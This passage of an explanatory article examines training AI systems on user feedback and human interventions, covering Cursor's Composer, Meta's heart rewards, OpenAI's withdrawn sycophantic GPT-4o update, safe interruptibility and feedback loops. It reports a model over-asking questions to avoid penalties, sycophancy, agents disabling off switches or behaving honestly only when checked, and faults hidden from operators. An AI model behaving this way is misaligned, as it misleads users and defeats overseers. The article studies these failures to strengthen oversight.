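The second failure was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the behavior.

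Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such tricks more likely but also easier to expose. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want to get something done, so each attempt to exploit the reward helps reveal a problem to fix.

This argument is convincing for tricks that annoy people, because a programmer will soon notice an agent that makes broken calls or asks endless questions. But as Jackson and colleagues say, it requires the reward to capture what users want. It also works poorly for harm users can't see, such as a security flaw. Cursor discovered even the excessive questions by tracking how often Composer made edits.

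If a user rejects the result of a long task, such as a three-hour session, a single negative reward gives little information about which of hundreds of steps was wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added training with text feedback on particular points in a session.

### Hearts and thumbs

Users can also like behavior that doesn't benefit them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this at Meta, whose chatbot lets people add a heart to a reply. They trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

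The weight on hearts was 0 in one version of the chatbot, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. The researchers tested each version on at least a million requests:

| Version | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

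People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes said it in reply after reply when the user typed gibberish or just "ok". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Only about 0.1% of replies originally got a heart, so the 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The drop in the helpfulness score affects the other replies too. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. The researchers preferred the moderate version.

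*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found similar problems with thumbs-up data. Users often skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favors long answers over questions. Composer's reward had the opposite bias, which suggests that neither tendency comes from users' real preferences about questions. Users also tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers used these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, not as a direct reward.

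*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behavior separately. If one rises while others get worse, the developer can see what the model is exploiting and change the reward for that behavior.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

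The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favors agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no test of the ratings alone, so it is unclear how much of the problem they caused.

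OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model shows why the usual checks can fail. Standard tests of the model's behavior looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and later said this was the wrong decision.

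The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they relied on much the same information as the reward. If people press thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, training on those ratings makes it flatter them more, and a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement. Cursor's argument about unforgiving users doesn't apply here, because a programmer's code eventually fails if the agent does bad work, but someone who gets bad personal advice may be grateful for it.

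The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but Meta's results suggest the benefit depends on how a company measures satisfaction. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. But training on hearts produced a less helpful chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

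## Deciding when intervention data is safe to train on

How much harm a wrong label causes depends mostly on what the developer does with it. It could waste a minute of a reviewer's time, or it could teach a robot to stay where its supervisor never needs to step in.

### Four uses, from least to most risky

| Use | What a wrong label does | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cases to inspect | Sends a reviewer to a harmless case, or leaves a faulty one unread | The reviewer sees at once that a case is harmless, but nobody notices the unread one |
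| Training a detector | Makes the detector block good actions or let faults through | Users complain about blocked work, but not about faults they can't see either |
| Training a policy to imitate corrections | Teaches the policy a bad action | The operator, if the action fails visibly |
| Rewarding a policy for avoiding interventions | Rewards the policy for faults that people miss | Possibly nobody, because the intervention rate improves |

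Using intervention data for inspection is safest because a person looks at the case before anything changes. A detector's mistakes affect real actions, but the developer can adjust its threshold or switch it off without retraining the system it monitors. Training the system to imitate operators changes its behavior everywhere it runs, so one operator's habit of braking late can spread to a whole fleet.

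A policy trained by imitation tends to copy a bad action about as often as it appears in similar situations in the data. Reinforcement learning is not limited to that frequency because it searches for whatever scores well, so a fault that people overlook once a month can become something the system does every day.

This order assumes similar stakes. A detector that replaces the operator in a car needs far more care than a penalty for interventions in a simulator.

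### Fewer faults or fewer chances to intervene

A penalty for interventions is supposed to make the system commit fewer faults. The system can reduce the penalty just as well by making its faults harder to catch. Suppose that 10 of every 100 actions are faulty and that the operator has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4%:

| | Faults | Interventions | Faults nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
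| Before training | 10 | 11.6 | 2 |
| The system commits half as many faults | 5 | 7.8 | 1 |
| The operator catches half as large a share of faults | 10 | 7.6 | 6 |

With a penalty of 1 per intervention, the last outcome scores slightly better than the real improvement, although it triples the number of uncaught faults. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If a coding agent happens to bundle ten changes into one long command that nobody reads, the lack of intervention reinforces the bundling. Composer's excessive questions came from a similar gap in its reward.

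### Safely interruptible agents

Interventions can distort learning even when nobody penalizes them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes from 1 to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. The robot then has more reason to stay indoors, although its designers consider the boxes outside more important.

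Deleting interrupted runs from the data is not a reliable solution because, as Orseau and Armstrong warn, it is likely to introduce its own bias. If an operator stops a robot only when it is about to fall down the stairs, the remaining data will include only runs in which it handled the stairs safely.

Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior. Let π be the robot's policy and π_INT the policy that the operator imposes, such as standing still. The robot then acts according to

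$$
\pi_{\text{executed}}(a\mid s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big[1-\theta_t I(s)\big]\,\pi(a\mid s).
$$

I(s) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly situation s warrants an interruption. The factor θ_t limits how reliably the robot obeys at time t. It starts below 1, so that the robot can sometimes ignore an interruption and explore what would have followed without it, and rises towards 1.

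A policy is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, some such schedule for θ_t exists under which the policy still learns the original task. This means that if the interruptions stopped, its choices would in the long run be as good as those of the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The robot therefore has to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

#### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

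Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for estimating the value of an action from the reward r and the value of the next situation s′:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\\
\text{Sarsa:}\quad & Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}})
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the warehouse robot has just gone outside, carrying a box is worth 1, shutting down is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 0.9 whether or not it rains, because it uses the best available next action. Sarsa uses the action the robot carried out, so its estimate is 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. If it rains half the time, the average is 0.45, and Sarsa learns to avoid going out.

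Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it calculates the value using a next action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. HIL-SERL's update rule also draws the next action from the robot's own policy, although the proof doesn't cover its neural networks.

The proof rests on strong assumptions:

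- The reward for the task is correct.
- There is a finite number of situations, and the robot can get from any of them to any other. This excludes accidents that it can't undo.
- The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, including the actions that the operator keeps stopping. The stop button must therefore sometimes fail, which would be unacceptable in a car.
- The result describes behavior in the limit and gives no assurance about the first million steps.

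They also leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, such as the policy gradient that Cursor uses for Tab, can be made safe in this way.

#### What other algorithms learn to do

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to more algorithms and tested them in small artificial worlds. In one, a supervisor can stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then become random.

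The third test involves a task with a flaw in its reward. The agent can do the task in a simulation or in reality. In the simulation, it gets 0 if it is honest and 1 if it exploits the flaw. In reality, it gets 2 if it is honest and 3 if it exploits the flaw. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent gets −3.

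| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? | Behavior in the third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and repaired Sarsa | No | Yes | Chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Chose the simulation, where nobody was checking, and exploited the flaw |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Was honest in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality |

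Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and keep whichever earns the most reward. In the third test, they found in all 100 training runs the policy that fooled the supervisor. Q-learning earned much less, but Langlois and Everitt call it arguably preferable because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward. The whisky shows the drawback of an algorithm that ignores interventions, since Q-learning also ignores damage that changes its own actions.

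Choosing Q-learning doesn't help if the developer puts the intervention into the reward. RLIF penalizes interventions, so avoiding takeovers becomes the task itself, and Q-learning will optimize for that as it would for any other reward. Training a policy against a detector can also make the detector less effective.

Rewarding a system for being corrected has the opposite flaw, since it encourages mistakes that prompt the operator to intervene. Q-OIL therefore uses two separate value estimates.

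### Feedback loops

A model that changes what people do also changes the labels it later learns from. Hospitals encountered this problem early because doctors act on a model's warnings, and the outcomes go into the records used to update the model.

Researchers simulated the effect with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. Their first model predicted which patients would die, and simulated doctors treated the patients it flagged. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it leaves unflagged, after being retrained once on the resulting records. The researchers held its sensitivity, the share of deaths it predicts, at 90%. The loss varied with how well the treatment worked and how often doctors followed the model.

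Using one model can also make the data less reliable for training another. In simulations reported in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when a model for kidney injury was already in use. Preventing one complication can also prevent the death that would have followed, which changes the link between early signs and death in the records. This only requires that the first model's warnings work, so it could also happen outside simulations.

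The same thing can happen with a coding agent. Suppose a detector flags 100 commands, 40 of which would do harm, and users stop 30 of those 40, so the log shows only 10 harmful outcomes. If the developer counts the stopped commands as harmless, the retrained detector estimates the risk at 10% instead of 40%. With a warning threshold of 20%, it no longer warns users about these commands, and more of the harmful ones run.

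Counting every stopped command as harmful creates a different feedback loop. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital requires at least 10% before offering a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. The patients die without the machine, and the updated model puts such patients' chance at 0%. Similarly, a detector that always blocks a harmless command could never collect evidence that the command is safe.

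Repeatedly updating a model after interventions can make its actual performance worse even while the fitting procedure improves, as Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) show in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this problem in a real system. Scottish family doctors could already see the tool's scores and act on them when its developers built the next version.

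#### When a good detector looks bad

Warnings that succeed in preventing harm also distort measurements of a model's accuracy. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a medical model whose real accuracy stayed constant while doctors acted on more of its alerts. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, by about 65%. A hospital that trusted those figures might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

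They correct the precision with

$$
P(\text{harm without the model}\mid\text{alert})=P(\text{harm}\mid\text{alert})-\frac{\Delta}{P(\text{alert})},
$$

where Δ is the change in the overall harm rate that the model caused. Suppose a detector raises an alert for 10% of commands, 20% of those still end in harm, and the detector has reduced overall harm from 5% to 3%. Its true precision is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%. The difficulty is in estimating Δ, which requires knowing everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome. The correction also assumes that the model affects people only through its alerts.

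Withholding the alerts in a random share of cases avoids these assumptions, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it may put patients at risk once doctors rely on the model. A developer of coding agents can limit withholding to actions that users can undo, as with randomized review.

#### When a detector replaces the operator

Human labels can also become scarce. Since August 14, 2026, Anthropic has started new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. In auto mode, a classifier decides on most actions that a person would once have approved or denied. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and Claude can't make progress. The remaining human decisions therefore come disproportionately from sessions where the classifier has already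 blocked several actions.

Prompts were already becoming less common before the change. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week.

Since the classifier caught far more planted commands than people did, bringing back the old prompts just to collect labels would not be worthwhile. But without an independent source of labels, a developer can only retrain the classifier on its own decisions and the faults that someone happened to report. Having careful auditors label a small random sample would take less work than prompting every user and produce better labels.

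### The case for and against training on interventions

The best argument for training on interventions is that they come from situations where the system actually fails, including ones no test designer would think of. The person who intervened often knew things that an annotator reading the log later can't, such as what the project was for. Repairs can be fast, as with Composer, and nobody has to hire annotators.

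Ignoring interventions has drawbacks too. If a thousand drivers have braked at the same badly marked junction, a carmaker that leaves its system unchanged is knowingly exposing the next driver to the same fault. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analyzing overrides and feeding patterns of disagreement back into training. In the robot experiments by Ai and colleagues, corrections improved performance far more than the same number of new demonstrations.

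The case against training on interventions is that it can weaken them both as a last line of defense and as a way to measure whether the system is safe. Once a developer has trained a system to avoid interventions, a low intervention rate no longer shows that the system is good. Each round of training leaves behind the faults people didn't notice, so the system's faults become harder to see. Meanwhile, its operators get less practice at intervening and more reasons to trust it. By the time an unseen fault does visible damage, several versions may already have been trained on data that counted the lack of intervention as approval.

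Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. The case against training on intervention data is strongest when the data is used to penalize a model for interventions or to train detectors that replace people. It is weak against using interventions to choose cases for inspection, and only moderate against imitating good corrections. A developer can get most of the benefits from those last two uses. A penalty for interventions is hard to justify without a separate reward for the task and a measure of failure that doesn't depend on anyone intervening.

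### The EU AI Act and operators' consent

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight and feedback loops for "high-risk" systems, such as many used in hiring or medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant is usually not in this category.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The system's provider must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article doesn't mention training on interventions. A policy that has learned to avoid interventions could make overseers less likely to see a reason to press the stop button, even though the button still works, and this would defeat the article's purpose.

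The European Commission's *Article 15* text covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. A robot that updates itself from each day's takeovers clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" if a company retrains its model in-house and releases a new version each month.

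Neither duty applies yet. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, took effect on July 27, 2026 and set new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | When the duties start |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Machinery, including many robots | Equivalent rules under the separate Machinery Regulation, due to apply by August 2, 2028 |

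Cars also come under their own sector's rules. Systems already on the market at the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and it isn't obvious whether routine retraining would count.

EU data-protection law already applies, and the amended Act leaves it in force. A takeover log that identifies the driver is personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for using it. Consent is one possible basis, but it is doubtful for employees, who may feel unable to refuse. Customers can refuse more easily, and Anthropic analyzed flagged sessions only from accounts that had opted in to such use. Opting out is another source of selection, so the developer should record how many people opted out and in which settings.

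Being open with operators also matters for safety. A warehouse worker who suspects that her employer counts her interventions against her, or uses them to train her replacement, may hesitate before stopping a robot. Employers should tell operators how they will use the log, keep it out of performance reviews, and let operators object to training on their interventions without losing the ability to intervene.

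### Conditions that a developer can check

Inspecting intervention data requires only the first two of these conditions, while training a detector or a policy on it requires all five. A developer who penalizes interventions should meet all five before training starts.

1. **A defined fault.** The developer writes down what the label is supposed to mark, precisely enough for two people to apply it separately. To check this, both can judge the same 100 cases. If they often disagree, or if purity changes sharply when a different auditor takes over, the definition is too vague.

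2. **A randomly drawn audit sample.** It has to include silent cases, and the software has to record each case's chance of selection. A breach is easy to spot: the selection probabilities are missing, or every known fault in the files comes from an intervention or a complaint.

3. **Some interventions that nobody uses for training.** The developer can randomly choose 10% of operators and keep their interventions for testing. If the intervention rate falls for the other operators but not for these, the system has probably adapted to particular people instead of getting better at the task. This test can't reveal faults that have become harder for everyone to see, which is why it doesn't replace the audit. If the same interventions appear in both the training and test files, the developer has broken the condition.

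4. **Failures tracked beside intervention rates.** The warning sign is an intervention rate that falls while the audited failure rate stays level or rises. In the earlier example with 100 actions, both outcomes of training reduced interventions by about a third. An audit of 1,000 random actions would find about 50 faults after the honest improvement and about 100 if the faults had only become harder to catch. Rare faults need much larger samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2 faults per 1,000 actions to 1, the developer would have to audit about 23,500 actions before the change and as many after it.

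5. **Rollback.** The developer keeps the previous version, along with a list of the interventions that each version learned from. Restoring the old model is not enough if the bad labels remain in the data, because the next round of training will bring the problem back. A rehearsal will expose a breach: the team chooses one day's interventions, assumes they were all wrong, and tries to restore a version that never learned from them. If nobody can say which version that is, or if restoring it takes longer than users can safely wait, the system isn't ready to learn from its operators.
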